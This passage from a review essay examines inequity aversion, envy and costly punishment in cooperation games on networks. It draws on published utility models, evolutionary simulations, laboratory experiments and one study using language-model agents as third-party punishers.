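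Suppose A has an alpha of 4 and a beta of 0.6, and punishment costs 0.2 per point taken away. B is the exploiter from the table, and A's other three neighbours earned 12 each by cooperating. A round then goes like this:

1. A observes that B earned 14 and defected on V, who cooperated and has a clean record.
2. A judges that B's unjust gain of 2 accounts for its entire lead of 2, so w is 1. A's utility is 12 − 2 = 10.
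3. A punishes B by taking 2.5 points at a cost of 0.5, which leaves both with 11.5. B has lost more than it gained by exploiting V.
4. A updates its records. B now has a mark against it, and A does not, because its punishment was justified.

A's utility after punishing is 11.5. Without the weights it would be 10, the same as before punishing, because A would lose 1.5 from being 0.5 behind each of its three honest neighbours. The weights remove this loss because those neighbours gained their lead fairly.

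This also eases the dilution problem, in which an agent with many neighbours gains too little from punishing any one of them. An enforcer with k neighbours, level with all except the defector, now punishes if

c < αw/(k + αw).

For an enforcer with an alpha of 4 and a w of 1, the limit is 0.50 with four neighbours and 0.17 with twenty, compared with 0.20 and 0.04 under the unweighted formula. At a cost of 0.2, this enforcer could act alone with up to 15 neighbours, rather than three.

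The weights work badly when only part of a neighbour's lead is unjust. If the hub with ten neighbours exploits one of them, it earns 32, of which only 2 points are an unjust gain. Its lead over A is 20, so w is 0.1, and A would punish only at a cost below 0.09. At the usual cost of 0.2, A would not punish the hub. At a cost of 0.05, A would punish until it had removed the whole lead, because the formula is linear, and the hub would lose 21 points over an unjust gain of 2. Limiting what each agent may take to the unjust gain plus a margin for deterrence would prevent this, but that limit would be a rule about punishment and not part of the utility function.

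### The agent that hits back

Whether w should be 1 or 0 for the retaliator, B, depends entirely on V's record. Suppose agents ignore the record and count anyone who defects as bad. They then count B as bad for retaliating against V. They also count as bad any agent that defects on B for this, and so on along the network. The sensible response is never to retaliate, which leaves V free to exploit other agents.

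The theory of reputation has a solution, the standing rule, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it by defecting on a partner who is in good standing. Defecting on a partner in bad standing doesn't affect an agent's own standing, and an agent can recover its standing by cooperating. V lost its standing by defecting on B, so B kept its own when it defected on V in return. A therefore sets w to 0 and does not punish B. The same rule can cover costly punishment, so that an agent that takes points from an honest hub out of envy loses its own standing.

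But the rule depends on agents agreeing about who is in good standing. If A missed V's first defection, it will mistake B for an exploiter and punish it. Neighbours who did see that defection will think A has punished an innocent agent, and may punish A. A single missed observation can therefore start a chain of punishments in which everyone believes they are following the rule. This is likely to be common on a network, because agents do not see most of the games others play.

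The rule also sets no limit on retaliation. V gained 2 points by exploiting B. If V then cooperates with all four of its neighbours to make amends and they all defect, V earns nothing instead of 12, while each neighbour earns 5 from V and none of these gains counts as unjust. An opportunist could seek out agents in bad standing and exploit them without being punished. One remedy is to excuse a gain from retaliation only up to the amount the retaliator had lost. B lost 3 points when V defected and gained 2 by retaliating, so it would still have a w of 0, but bystanders who joined in would not.

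### The closest published models

In a two-player model, Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, let a player's concern for another depend on how the other has behaved. Her utility is

U = (1 − m) × own payoff + m × other's payoff,

where m takes one value if the other player has less than she does and another if he has more. If he has misbehaved, m falls by a fixed amount. From 903 choices, Charness and Rabin estimated an m of 0.42 towards someone poorer and 0.02 towards someone richer, with a drop of 0.11 for misbehaviour. On average, then, people hardly minded that another player was ahead unless he had misbehaved, which is the pattern that w is meant to capture. The resentment was weak, however. An m of 0.02 − 0.11 = −0.09 is equivalent to an alpha of 0.09, and someone with that alpha would turn down only ultimatum offers below about 7.5 percent.

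Players reacted to bad behaviour mostly by refusing to help. In one choice, a player could give up 25 of her 400 points to raise the other player from 400 to 750. About half did so when the other player had made no move. When he had turned down 550 points each to put her in this position, only 7 percent did so in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley. In another choice, she could cut his payoff from 750 to 400 without losing any points herself. After a selfish move, 33 percent did this, hardly more than the 31 percent when he had made no move. After a generous move, 6 percent did. These figures are rough, with around 30 people in each condition, but they suggest that a kind act makes the other player's lead more acceptable.

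Charness and Rabin's appendix comes even closer to a weight with a standing rule. Each player has a "demerit" between 0 and 1, which measures how far her behaviour falls short of the concern for others that a decent person would show. The higher her demerit, the less other players care about her payoff, and they may give up some of their own to reduce it. A player can treat an undeserving partner worse without being at fault, because the model takes the partner's demerit into account. But a player's demerit applies to her whole payoff, even if she is poor, and in equilibrium everyone agrees on each player's demerit. Charness and Rabin did not fit this version to their data, and they regard it as a way of thinking about the results because it has so many free parameters.

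Another approach looks at what the richer player could have done instead. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) defines the kindness of an action as the payoff gap it creates between two players, multiplied by an "intention factor" between 0 and 1. In the simple version, when a player leaves the other behind, the factor is 1 if she could have treated him better and lower if she could not. The factor closely resembles w, but depends on her options rather than on how she won her lead.

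Falk and Fischbacher based the factor on a questionnaire in which 111 students in Zurich rated hypothetical divisions of 10 francs from −100 (most unkind) to 100 (most kind). Keeping 8 francs and giving 2 averaged −72 when any division was possible, −32 when there was no alternative, and −9 when all the alternatives were worse for the recipient. If these ratings translated directly into weights, a lead the richer player could not avoid would still have a w of about 0.44 (32/72). Hypothetical ratings are weak evidence about what people would pay to do, but they suggest that people dislike inequality even when nobody is to blame.

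People's choices also depend on the alternatives. Capraro and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by List in which dictators had $10 and recipients had $5. When dictators could only give, about 70 percent gave something. When they could also take a dollar, the most common choice was to give nothing, and only 20 percent took the dollar. Giving nothing probably seems mean when the only alternative is to give, but decent when taking is also possible. A utility function that depends only on payoffs assigns giving nothing the same utility in both cases.

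The intention factor concerns how B treated A, so on a network it can miss how B treated others. The exploiter cooperated with A, which is the best it could do for A, so A would have little reason to think it unkind, whatever it did to V. The factor does not help the retaliator either, since B could have treated V better and the factor ignores what V had done before.

The model designed most directly for agents on networks is in *Human-inspired computational fairness* (de Jong and Tuyls, 2011). Its agents learn individually, and they respond to unfairness as people sometimes do, either by giving up some of their own reward to punish an unfair agent or by refusing to deal with it in future. De Jong and Tuyls wanted agents to reach fair outcomes even if some others in the system care only about their own rewards, because designers cannot always control who joins a system.

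The victim, V, loses nothing by cutting its link with the exploiter, B, because it earned 0 from B anyway, while B loses 5. If the bystander, A, cuts its link with B, A and B each lose 3 and the gap between them stays the same, so neither Fehr and Schmidt's formula nor the weighted version would ever make A do this. A bystander who shuns an exploiter must either resent the conduct itself or expect the threat to change the exploiter's behaviour.

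### Is lucky success unjust?

The models don't specify how to treat luck. If the hub got its ten links by chance, it has exploited no one, but it has not earned its lead either. *Luck or merit* (Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2007 study by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, which found that people hold different ideals of fairness. Egalitarians want equal shares, and libertarians think people should keep what their merit brings them. Liberal egalitarians fall in between, because they hold people responsible for their choices but not for their luck. An egalitarian would give the hub's lead a high w and a libertarian would give it 0. A liberal egalitarian's w would depend on whether the hub had worked to make its links or been born into them. If all three types live on the same network, they will disagree about whom to punish even when they agree on the facts.

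Surveys and experiments in many countries have found that people, including children, accept inequality more readily when it results from merit than from luck. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested whether the source of inequality affects cooperation. They recruited 380 British adults online and put them in groups of four for ten rounds of a public good game with a return of 0.5. Two members of each group received 20 tokens a round and the other two received 80. Chance decided who was rich in some groups, and performance in a word-coding task did in others. In a third set, members knew only that the two methods were equally likely.

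In 41 of the 95 groups, members also voted each round on a fine of 0, 30, 60 or 80 percent of whatever each person kept. Any fine cost every member 4 tokens. Fines of 60 and 80 percent made contributing profitable even for a selfish player. Poor members stood to gain from these fines whatever the source of the inequality, since each would earn 96 tokens if everyone contributed fully under a fine and 20 if nobody contributed.

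| Source of inequality | Average fine the poor voted for | Average fine the rich voted for | Share of tokens the poor contributed when the fine was 0 or 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 42 percent | 25 percent | 62 percent |
| Merit | 39 percent | 28 percent | 78 percent |
| Either, equally likely | 34 percent | 29 percent | 82 percent |

Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that the poor tolerate inequality that comes from merit and resist inequality that comes from luck. The votes support this only weakly. The poor voted for significantly higher fines than the rich only under luck, but the fines the poor voted for were almost the same under luck and merit. The gap between the votes of rich and poor also did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Groups ended up with a fine of 60 or 80 percent in about 30 percent of rounds in all three conditions.

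The contributions are better evidence. With fines too low to force people to contribute, the poor gave significantly less when the inequality came from luck than when it came from merit, but only in groups that could vote on fines. In the other 54 groups, the poor gave about 70 percent of their tokens in both cases. It is not clear why the source of the inequality mattered only when people could vote.

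Malthouse found in another public good experiment that the cause of people's wealth was largely irrelevant. How much others thought someone should contribute depended more on whether that person was rich or poor than on whether they had earned their wealth or been lucky. In both experiments, the poor gave a larger share of their wealth than the rich did. But Malthouse found that the cause of wealth mattered most when it was uncertain, while Chaudhuri and colleagues' participants treated uncertain wealth much like earned wealth.

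Even people who care about desert need to know what others have. In an experiment reported in *Promoting Cooperation in an Unequal World* (Chen, D'Attoma and colleagues, 2025), students earned their tokens for a public good game by solving sums. In some groups, two of the four members received three times as much for each correct answer. At first players could see one another's contributions but not their endowments, so they could not tell a poor player who gave 10 of her 12 tokens from a rich one who gave 10 of his 36. Punishment did little to reduce inequality. In a second study, everyone's endowment became public after ten rounds. Contributions then rose only in groups that could punish, mainly because the advantaged members gave more.

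The advantaged members were also willing to pay more than the others to keep their endowments secret. Chen and colleagues suggest that these members wanted to hide how much of their wealth was due to luck. They may equally have wanted to avoid punishment for giving a small share of a large endowment, which would also be a reason to hide earned wealth.

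## Does punishing richer neighbours spread cooperation in simulated populations?

In an evolutionary simulation, each agent follows a simple rule, such as "always cooperate", and earns points by playing games with others. Agents with more points pass on their rules more often, either because they have more offspring or because others imitate them. A few agents also change rules at random. Researchers run the simulation for many generations and see which rules become common.

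Rules spread according to the points they earn, so the relief that an envious agent gets from punishing someone does not help its rule survive. In the group of four described earlier, the enforcer who punished the free rider ended up with 19 tokens, while the two contributors who did not punish kept their 24. In a simulation, other agents would copy those two, punishment would die out and free riding would return. Researchers call such contributors second-order free riders because they contribute to the project but do not help punish free riders.

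### Punishing the richer

Tamura, Morita and Ihara (2011), in *Evolution of egalitarian punishment*, compared two rules for deciding whom to punish. Under the classic rule, an agent sees what others did and punishes defectors. Under the egalitarian rule, it decides whom to punish by what others have earned. In a population divided into groups, the egalitarian rule promoted cooperation as effectively as the classic one.

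This makes sense within a single group, where whoever gives least always ends up richest. Before anyone punishes, payoffs reveal conduct perfectly.

Wealth gaps reveal exploitation less well on a scale-free network, where a few hubs have far more neighbours than everyone else and can be richer for that reason alone. Tamura and colleagues found that egalitarian punishment can be effective on such a network too, although that is a weaker claim than the one for groups. Exploitation widens a hub's lead. With the usual payoffs, a hub with five cooperating leaves leads each of them by 12 points if it cooperates and by 25 if it defects. A fine that grows with the gap would therefore take about twice as much from a defecting hub, but a cooperating hub would be fined too. Cooperation can spread through a population that regularly punishes agents who have done nothing wrong, and a simulation that measures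 only the level of cooperation will not detect this.

Matsuzawa, Tanimoto and colleagues, in *Effect of sanction motivated by jealousy to enhance cooperation*, had agents in a prisoner's dilemma sanction others out of jealousy of their higher payoffs. On a lattice, a grid where everyone has the same number of neighbours, cooperation was more robust when sanctions did more damage and did it more efficiently. On a scale-free network, they were surprised to find more cooperation when sanctioning used up more of the punisher's points. Fehr and Schmidt's model cannot produce that result, because its enforcers stop punishing when it uses up too many points. Simulated agents with a fixed rule keep punishing however many points it takes, and this affects only how many they have left when others decide whom to copy.

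### Punishers who keep the fine

Another way to protect punishers from second-order free riders is to let them profit from punishing. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simulates agents on a lattice, each with four neighbours, who play a public good game in overlapping groups of five. Each contributor puts in 1 unit, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among the five members, so each defector gains r/5 from every contributor in its group. An "egoistic" punisher contributes and then takes back a fraction of that r/5 from each defector, but loses some of its own payoff for each one it punishes.

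Without punishment, cooperators on this lattice survive only if r is above 3.74. In one run, Li and colleagues set r to 2, which gives each member the usual return of 0.4 per unit, and let punishers take back the full 0.4 at a cost of 0.5. Cooperators, defectors and punishers started in a prepared pattern. The defectors wiped out the second-order free riders, the cooperators who did not punish, because they had no defence of their own. The punishers then wiped out the defectors and, with nobody left to punish, behaved like ordinary cooperators.

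In that run, a punisher lost 0.1 to take 0.4 from a defector, or 0.25 per unit taken, which is close to the usual ratio in laboratory experiments. At other settings, punishers gain from punishing. With an r of 3.5, a cost of 0.3 and the full fine, a punisher recovers 0.7 from each defector and ends up 0.4 better off. A selfish agent would also punish under these conditions, so in this range the model no longer explains costly punishment.

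Li and colleagues also tested altruistic punishers, who give up some of their own payoff to punish and recover nothing. When r was 3.5 or more, egoistic punishers sustained cooperation at lower fines and higher costs than altruistic ones. This advantage disappeared when r was 2, but the altruistic punishers' fines were 2.5 times as large in that case. In a population without spatial structure, altruistic punishers who act individually die out, while egoistic ones can survive.

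The results are more complicated when punishers pay a fixed fee in advance, whether or not anyone in the group defects. Defectors then spread among cooperators, cooperators among punishers and punishers among defectors, as in rock-paper-scissors, and all three types may survive. When all three survive, a heavier fine leaves the level of cooperation about the same but reduces the number of punishers, because they remove defectors so quickly that cooperators who don't pay the fee displace some of the punishers.

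Egoistic punishers respond to conduct and ignore wealth, so an honest hub would lose nothing to them. A defector loses to each punisher at most what it gained from that punisher's contribution. This is close to the limit suggested in the previous section, under which an agent may take back an unjust gain but not a neighbour's whole lead.

### Envy and guilt without punishment

Fehr and Schmidt found that envy undermines cooperation in groups whose members cannot punish each other, but supports it when they can. *Inequality-induced emotions might promote cooperation in evolutionary games* uses a simulation to test whether envy undermines cooperation when punishment is not possible.

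*Inequality-induced emotions might promote cooperation in evolutionary games* (2023) describes agents that play with fixed neighbours and imitate those who seem to be doing better. In most such models agents compare payoffs, but here they compare utilities, so envy lowers the utility of an agent that is behind and guilt lowers the utility of one that is ahead. Envy hindered the evolution of cooperation, mainly by weakening cooperators, while guilt promoted it by weakening defectors. Envy also made payoffs less fair, and guilt made them fairer.

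A simplified model in the appendix to Hughes and colleagues' paper helps to explain why. In the short run, every cooperator earns c and every defector earns a larger amount, d. Suppose a share p of a large population cooperates. A cooperator is behind the defectors, who make up 1 − p of the population, so envy costs it α(1 − p)(d − c). A defector is ahead of the cooperators, and guilt costs it βp(d − c). A defector's lead in utility is then

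(d − c) × [1 + α(1 − p) − βp].

The table gives the part in square brackets, which is how many times larger the lead is than it would be without feelings.

| Share who cooperate | Envy only (alpha 1) | Guilt only (beta 0.6) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.90 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 50 percent | 1.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 90 percent | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Envy harms cooperators most when they are rare and still need to spread, while guilt helps them most when they are already common. With a beta below 1, guilt shrinks the defector's lead but never removes it, so cooperators still need another advantage, such as neighbours who also cooperate. The calculation leaves out neighbours and gives only the direction of each feeling's effect.

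An envious agent in these models can act on its envy only by copying the agent it envies. If it can punish that agent instead, envy may help cooperation spread. In Hughes and colleagues' analysis, this works when the first thing agents learn is to defect, as in Harvest, where they start by eating too many apples and can then avoid fines by eating fewer.

### Avoiding unequal partners

An agent can also refuse to play with anyone whose payoff is too different from its own. Ahmed and Karlapalem (2014), in *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation*, wanted to find out whether this could sustain cooperation among agents that do not remember who did what. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects, and has a sensitivity to inequality, lambda (λ), between 0 and 5. It accepts a partner with probability

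exp(−λ × gap),

where the gap is the difference between their total points so far in that generation. A partner who is poorer by 1 point is as unwelcome as one who is richer by 1 point. With a gap of 1, an agent accepts 61 percent of the time if its lambda is 0.5 and less than 1 percent of the time if it is 5. Both agents must accept before they play.

A typical run had 250 agents. Each one looked at eight others chosen at random and approached the one whose points total was closest to its own. Two cooperators earned 1 point each and two defectors 0.45 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned 1.45 and left the cooperator with nothing. These payoffs correspond to a cooperator giving up 0.45 points to give its partner 1. To form the next generation, the researchers repeatedly drew two agents at random and copied the one with more points. One copy in ten had its type reset at random,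 which kept producing new defectors.

Everyone starts a generation with zero points, so nobody refuses the first game and defectors exploit some cooperators. After that game, such a defector has 1.45 points and its victim has none. If the victim's lambda is 4, it will accept the defector again only 0.3 percent of the time, even if the defector doesn't mind inequality. The victim can still play with other agents that have no points. As the generation goes on, agents play mostly with others that have about as many points as they do, and cooperators earn more from these games than defectors do.

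Cooperation started at 10 percent and rose above 75 percent for long stretches, with brief collapses. The collapses occurred because, when almost everyone cooperates, a tolerant agent (one with a low lambda) turns down fewer games and earns slightly more, so tolerance spreads until defectors can invade. In one episode, the cooperators' average lambda drifted from 4.2 to 0.3 over 400 generations, and cooperation fell from 84 to 8 percent. It recovered only when mutation produced a few cooperators with a high lambda. Letting agents search among more potential partners raised cooperation, while population size made little difference.

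Cooperation was steadier on a 12 by 12 lattice, where agents could play only with their four neighbours and be replaced only by copies of them. This protected cooperators who were next to one another, both because they had similar payoffs and because they stayed together from one generation to the next. But in both versions, cooperation disappeared when the cost of helping reached half the benefit.

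This rule also separates cooperators from one another. If two cooperators each have a lambda of 4 and one has played a single successful game more than the other, they will agree to play with a probability of about 3 in 10,000, although neither has exploited anyone. On a network with hubs, the rule would cut honest hubs off from their leaves. Ahmed and Karlapalem left more general networks to future work. *The Impact of Inequity Aversion on the Evolution of Cooperation* takes one step in that direction with agents that tend to cooperate with others whose payoffs are similar. It derives a condition under which cooperation is stable in public good games on random regular networks, where the links are random but every agent has the same degree, so the hub problem doesn't arise there either.

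Ahmed and Karlapalem base their model on Fehr and Schmidt's formula but reverse the order of its two weights, making the weight on being behind the smaller one even though they explain that being behind hurts more. This slip does not affect the simulation, because the agents react only to the size of the gap. The agents are not inequity-averse in Fehr and Schmidt's sense, since they do not maximise utility and never give up points to reduce another agent's payoff.

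### Letting the preference evolve

Ahmed and Karlapalem's agents inherited their sensitivity to inequality, so its strength could evolve, but they all responded to inequality by avoiding it. Other simulations compare different kinds of preference, including selfishness. If fairness preferences lower an agent's own payoff, it is unclear why evolution would produce them.

*Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2009) simulated agents that at first neither contributed nor punished. Groups of four played a public good game with the usual return of 0.4, and one unit spent on punishment took three from the target. Each agent had a level of contribution and a propensity to punish, k. If another member contributed less, the agent spent k times the difference on punishing that member. Agents whose wealth fell below zero died, and newcomers inherited their traits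 from the survivors.

These agents have no utility function, and their preferences determine only when they are dissatisfied. A dissatisfied agent changes its k by a small random amount, up or down. Selfish agents change it when they earn too little to cover their consumption. Others change it when they earn less than the rest of the group, or when they contribute at least as much as the others on average and earn no more than them. Hetzer and Sornette ran 800 groups for each kind of preference, over a million rounds, and compared the results with Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

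The selfish agents hardly punished. Only the last kind of agent, which was dissatisfied when it earned too little for what it had contributed, ended up punishing about as much as people do. Its most common k was about 0.2. Hetzer and Sornette call this preference "disadvantageous inequity aversion". It differs from Fehr and Schmidt's envy because Hetzer and Sornette use "inequity" for earnings that are out of line with contributions, and "inequality" for a gap in earnings alone. The agent that objects to any shortfall in earnings is the closest match to Fehr and Schmidt's alpha, and it punished far more than people do. The best-fitting agent's preference resembles the proportion test from the previous section.

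The simulation can't show that agents evolve to punish the right people, because they could punish only those who had contributed less. Antisocial punishment and punishing the lucky were therefore impossible.

When k is 0.2, a single punisher is enough to cancel the gain from contributing less. An agent that contributes one unit less saves 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and each higher contributor with a k of 0.2 then takes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from it. Hetzer and Sornette also fixed k at different values and found that cooperation jumped from zero to a substantial level when k was near 0.2. Above that point, agents spent less on punishing in total, because the threat of punishment was more often enough to sustain cooperation.

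The result probably also depends on how selection works in the model. The amount agents must consume follows the growth of their group's average wealth, so they survive by keeping up with the average. In a group of four, when an agent spends one unit to take three from another member, the average also falls by (1 + 3)/4 = 1, so the punisher's wealth relative to the average does not change. In a group of 20, the same punishment would lower the average by only 0.2 and the punisher's wealth relative to it by 0.8. Contributors who leave the punishing to others still gain relative to the average, so second-order free riding remains.

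*The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) extended the work to seven kinds of preference, which competed in pairs. Disadvantageous inequity aversion dominated the others and remained stable. With data from a third experiment included, the typical agent's spending on punishment was about a quarter of the difference in contributions, again close to what people do. A companion paper, *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013), found that populations ended up either defecting or coordinating, depending on which preferences predominated.

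A dislike of inequality can also spread without punishment. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell had pairs of agents play 50 rounds of dividing 10 units. In each round, both agents demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 without knowing the other's choice. They get what they demanded unless the demands total more than 10, when neither gets anything. Some agents are selfish. Fair-minded agents subtract a quarter of the payoff gap from their utility, whether they are ahead or behind (an alpha and a beta of 0.25). Each agent starts with random expectations, updates them as it sees what its partner demands, and chooses the demand with the highest expected utility.

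| Pair | Settled on an equal split | Average rounds to settle | Average total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 82 percent | 6.1 | 228 each |
| One of each | 90 percent | 4.9 | selfish 223, fair-minded 236 |
| Two fair-minded agents | 95 percent | 2.8 | 234 each |

The fair-minded agent earns more than the selfish one against either type of partner. As long as types with higher earnings grow faster, it eventually takes over the population, even if it starts out rare. Fair-minded pairs waste fewer rounds on incompatible demands, and a fair-minded agent is harder to push into a small share. Suppose an agent expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish agent asks for 2.5 once it thinks 7.5 is at least 50 percent likely, but a fair-minded one does so only at 71 percent. When a mixed pair settled on an unequal split, the fair-minded agent therefore got the larger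 share more than three times as often as the selfish one.

In Torsell's model, inequity aversion can evolve even when agents don't know their partner's type. Earlier work by Kim and Lee found that it evolved in a similar bargaining game only when agents knew this. But Torsell's bargaining game is an easy test for fairness, since an equal split wastes nothing and neither player can gain by abandoning it. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates out of guilt gives up points each time, so selection works against it.

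### What agents must see and pay

Simulated agents usually get exact information about one another for free. The models differ in what they assume agents can see.

| Model | What agents must see | Does punishing cost anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Tamura and colleagues, egalitarian rule | Payoffs | Yes |
| Matsuzawa and colleagues | Payoffs | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Contributions | Yes, but punishers recover some or all of it |
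| *Inequality-induced emotions might promote cooperation in evolutionary games* | Payoffs | No punishment |
| Ahmed and Karlapalem | Payoffs | No punishment |
| Hetzer and Sornette | Contributions and payoffs | Yes, one unit for every three taken |
| Torsell | The partner's demands | No punishment |

Seeing neighbours' payoffs is enough to guide punishment only if payoffs reflect conduct. They do in a group that shares one project, and to a lesser extent on a lattice, where no agent is rich just because it has more neighbours. Only Tamura and colleagues and Matsuzawa and colleagues tried payoff-based punishment on networks with hubs. Agents who misjudged a neighbour's earnings, as people in the Indian villages misjudged one another's links, could refuse honest partners under Ahmed and Karlapalem's rule and fine them under the egalitarian rule.

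The cost of punishment matters even when agents know exactly who defected. In *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs*, Vukov, Pinheiro and colleagues (2013) studied the prisoner's dilemma on networks with links patterned like those of real social networks. They found that the effect of punishing defectors depends strongly on how much it costs the punisher relative to the damage it does. Hetzer and Sornette also name efficient punishment, which costs the target more than the punisher, as key to their result. Neither finding about evolved punishment should hold where punishers lose one unit for every unit they take from a target, although the cooperators in the Zurich experiment were willing to punish at that rate.

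Researchers can also use language models as simulated agents, without giving them an explicit rule for when to punish. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave five models the role of a third party with $10. Each model saw one player divide $30 with another and could pay part of its own money to wipe out the first player's earnings. They also gave 54 people the same task.

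People punished less as the split became more equal and as punishment became more expensive. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to this pattern, though they punished very unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair splits at a high rate regardless of the cost, and Qwen-2.5 rarely punished at all. These are older models, and they differ too much for any single result to describe how language models punish.

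The test also cannot distinguish anger at an unfair division from envy of the person who made it, because the unfair player was also the richest. Suppose the first player keeps $25 and gives $5. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a third party with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6 has a utility of 1 if she does nothing and 4.7 if she pays $2 to punish. So she would punish even if she cared only about how much money each player had. Punishment was also cheap, since even spending the whole $10 would have removed $25.

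Zhou and colleagues then placed 104 agents based on GPT-4o on a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few connect distant agents. A fifth of the agents bore an unequal burden for helping others. In each of 30 rounds, a tenth of the links were active, and agents saw the decisions of their neighbours on those links. By the tenth round, most agents reported a sense of unfairness, including many who had not been treated unequally, and their stated willingness to help declined. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to perceived unfairness, but the agents also saw their neighbours becoming less helpful and may simply have copied them. The agents could not punish anyone, so the experiment does not show whether punishment would have stopped the decline.

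## What do people do on networks when wealth is visible?

Simulated agents punish or avoid richer neighbours because a researcher programmed them to. Experiments can test whether people do the same. In most of these experiments, the experimenters place participants on a network, where they play with their neighbours for money over several rounds.

### A network game with envy and guilt

Zhang and He built inequity aversion into a game on a network and tested it in a laboratory. Each player chooses how much to contribute, and her payoff is

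payoff = 10 × (own contribution + neighbours' contributions) − (own contribution)²/2.

A selfish player contributes 10 units wherever she is on the network, because any further unit would cost her more than the 10 points it brings her. If everyone does this on a star network with three leaves, the centre earns 350 points and each leaf earns 150.

For a player who contributes about 10, one unit more or less hardly affects her own payoff but changes each neighbour's by 10. Guilt should therefore lead the centre, who is ahead, to contribute more than 10, and envy should lead the leaves, who are behind, to contribute less. A leaf's best choice is 10/(1 + α), or 6.8 at the average α of 0.47 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. Zhang and He compared this with a "welfare preference", under which a player values her neighbours' payoffs whether they are ahead of her or behind. In that case everyone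 contributes more than 10, and players with more neighbours contribute more because their contributions help more people.

The 140 participants, mostly students at a Chinese university, played 20 rounds on four-person networks: a star, a circle, or a complete network with everyone linked to everyone else. Players changed partners every round and saw their neighbours' payoffs after each one. The centres of stars contributed 17.0 on average, which fits both theories. The leaves contributed 11.9, which fits only the welfare preference, since they usually earned much less than the centre (204 points against 357).

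The leaves could have narrowed the centre's lead at little loss to themselves. Contributing 6.8 instead of 10 would have reduced a leaf's earnings by about 5 points and the centre's by 32, a better ratio than participants get in most punishment experiments. The centre had done nothing wrong, so the leaves' restraint is evidence that people do not resent an honest hub as much as the formula predicts.

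On the circle and the complete network, inequity-averse players could also settle on a common contribution above 10, so average contributions there do not distinguish the theories. Zhang and He also fitted each theory to individual choices. After a penalty for extra parameters, inequity aversion fit worse than self-interest on all three networks, and did so again when they tripled the return on contributions for 100 new participants. The welfare preference fit best every time, though only narrowly on the circle with the higher return, where contributions were close to the selfish level.

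Players on the circle and the complete network who had earned less than all their neighbours contributed less in the next round, which looks like envy. But envy may not explain the drop on the complete network. The lowest earner there is always the player who contributed the most, and an unusually high contribution would tend to be followed by a lower one anyway.

### Showing people their neighbours' wealth

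Zhang and He always showed players their neighbours' payoffs, so their experiment could not measure the effect of seeing them. Nishi, Shirado and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks*, varied whether players could see their neighbours' wealth in 80 online sessions with 1,462 people. Each session lasted ten rounds and had about 17 players on a random network, with five neighbours each at the start. Each round, a player either paid 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100, or paid nothing. Players then saw what their neighbours had done, and some of them could cut a link or agree to form a new one.

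The researchers also varied starting wealth. In some sessions everyone began with 500 units. In the most unequal sessions, 30 percent of players, chosen at random, began with 1,150 units and the rest with 200. In half of all sessions, players could see their neighbours' current wealth. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything.

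When wealth was hidden, the Gini coefficient settled at about 0.16 wherever it had started. Visible wealth kept the early inequality alive.

| Gini coefficient at the start | Increase in the final Gini coefficient when wealth was visible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 |

Visible wealth also lowered cooperation by 21 percentage points, left players with about one fewer neighbour, and reduced average wealth by about 490 units. Starting inequality had no significant effect on cooperation or the number of links, but groups that started more unequal ended up somewhat poorer. In a new analysis of the same data, *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, Zhu (2026) notes that visible wealth reduced cooperation even when everyone started with the same amount.

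Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that players who can see that they are richer than their neighbours will feel guilty and cooperate more, while poorer players will cooperate less. In the most unequal sessions, however, the odds that a player cooperated were about half as high if she was richer than her neighbours' average, mainly because rich players who had defected kept defecting. In sessions that began equal, richer players did cooperate more, but mainly because those who had cooperated before kept cooperating. Players' wealth during the game depended partly on their own earlier choices, so these comparisons of richer and poorer players are weaker evidence than the effects of visibility, which the researchers assigned at random.

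Players could not tell how a rich neighbour had become rich. According to the paper's supplement, Nishi and colleagues did not tell players that some people had started with more, or show them their neighbours' other links. Players could see a neighbour's last move, but a large fortune might have come from luck, many links or earlier defections.

### Do people drop richer neighbours?

In these sessions, cutting a link was the only way to act against one neighbour without hurting the others. In *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games*, Ando, Nishi and Handcock (2025) studied how links changed in 20 groups of six people, who played a similar game for seven rounds and could see their neighbours' wealth. Links between two cooperators were the most likely to form and last. After accounting for this, two people were less likely to form or keep a link the larger the wealth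 gap between them.

Ahmed and Karlapalem's simulated agents did this, but the evidence that people do it out of dislike for inequality is weak. Either player could cut a link, and the analysis does not separate poor players leaving rich ones from rich players leaving poor ones. There were also no comparison groups with hidden wealth, and both effects of the wealth gap only just reached statistical significance.

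Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, recorded which partners people dropped. They had 1,080 people play 19 rounds on 40 networks of about 27 people each. Each player gave every partner the same amount, from 0 to 50 units, and in the basic version each partner received double that amount. Players could see their partners' wealth, and every three rounds they could drop one partner and propose a link to someone else.

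Players gave less when their partners were richer. Those who dropped a partner tended to drop a richer one, even when the researchers controlled for how cooperative the partners were. Envy could explain both results, but not why the same people preferred richer candidates when they looked for a new partner. An envious player would avoid links to people richer than herself.

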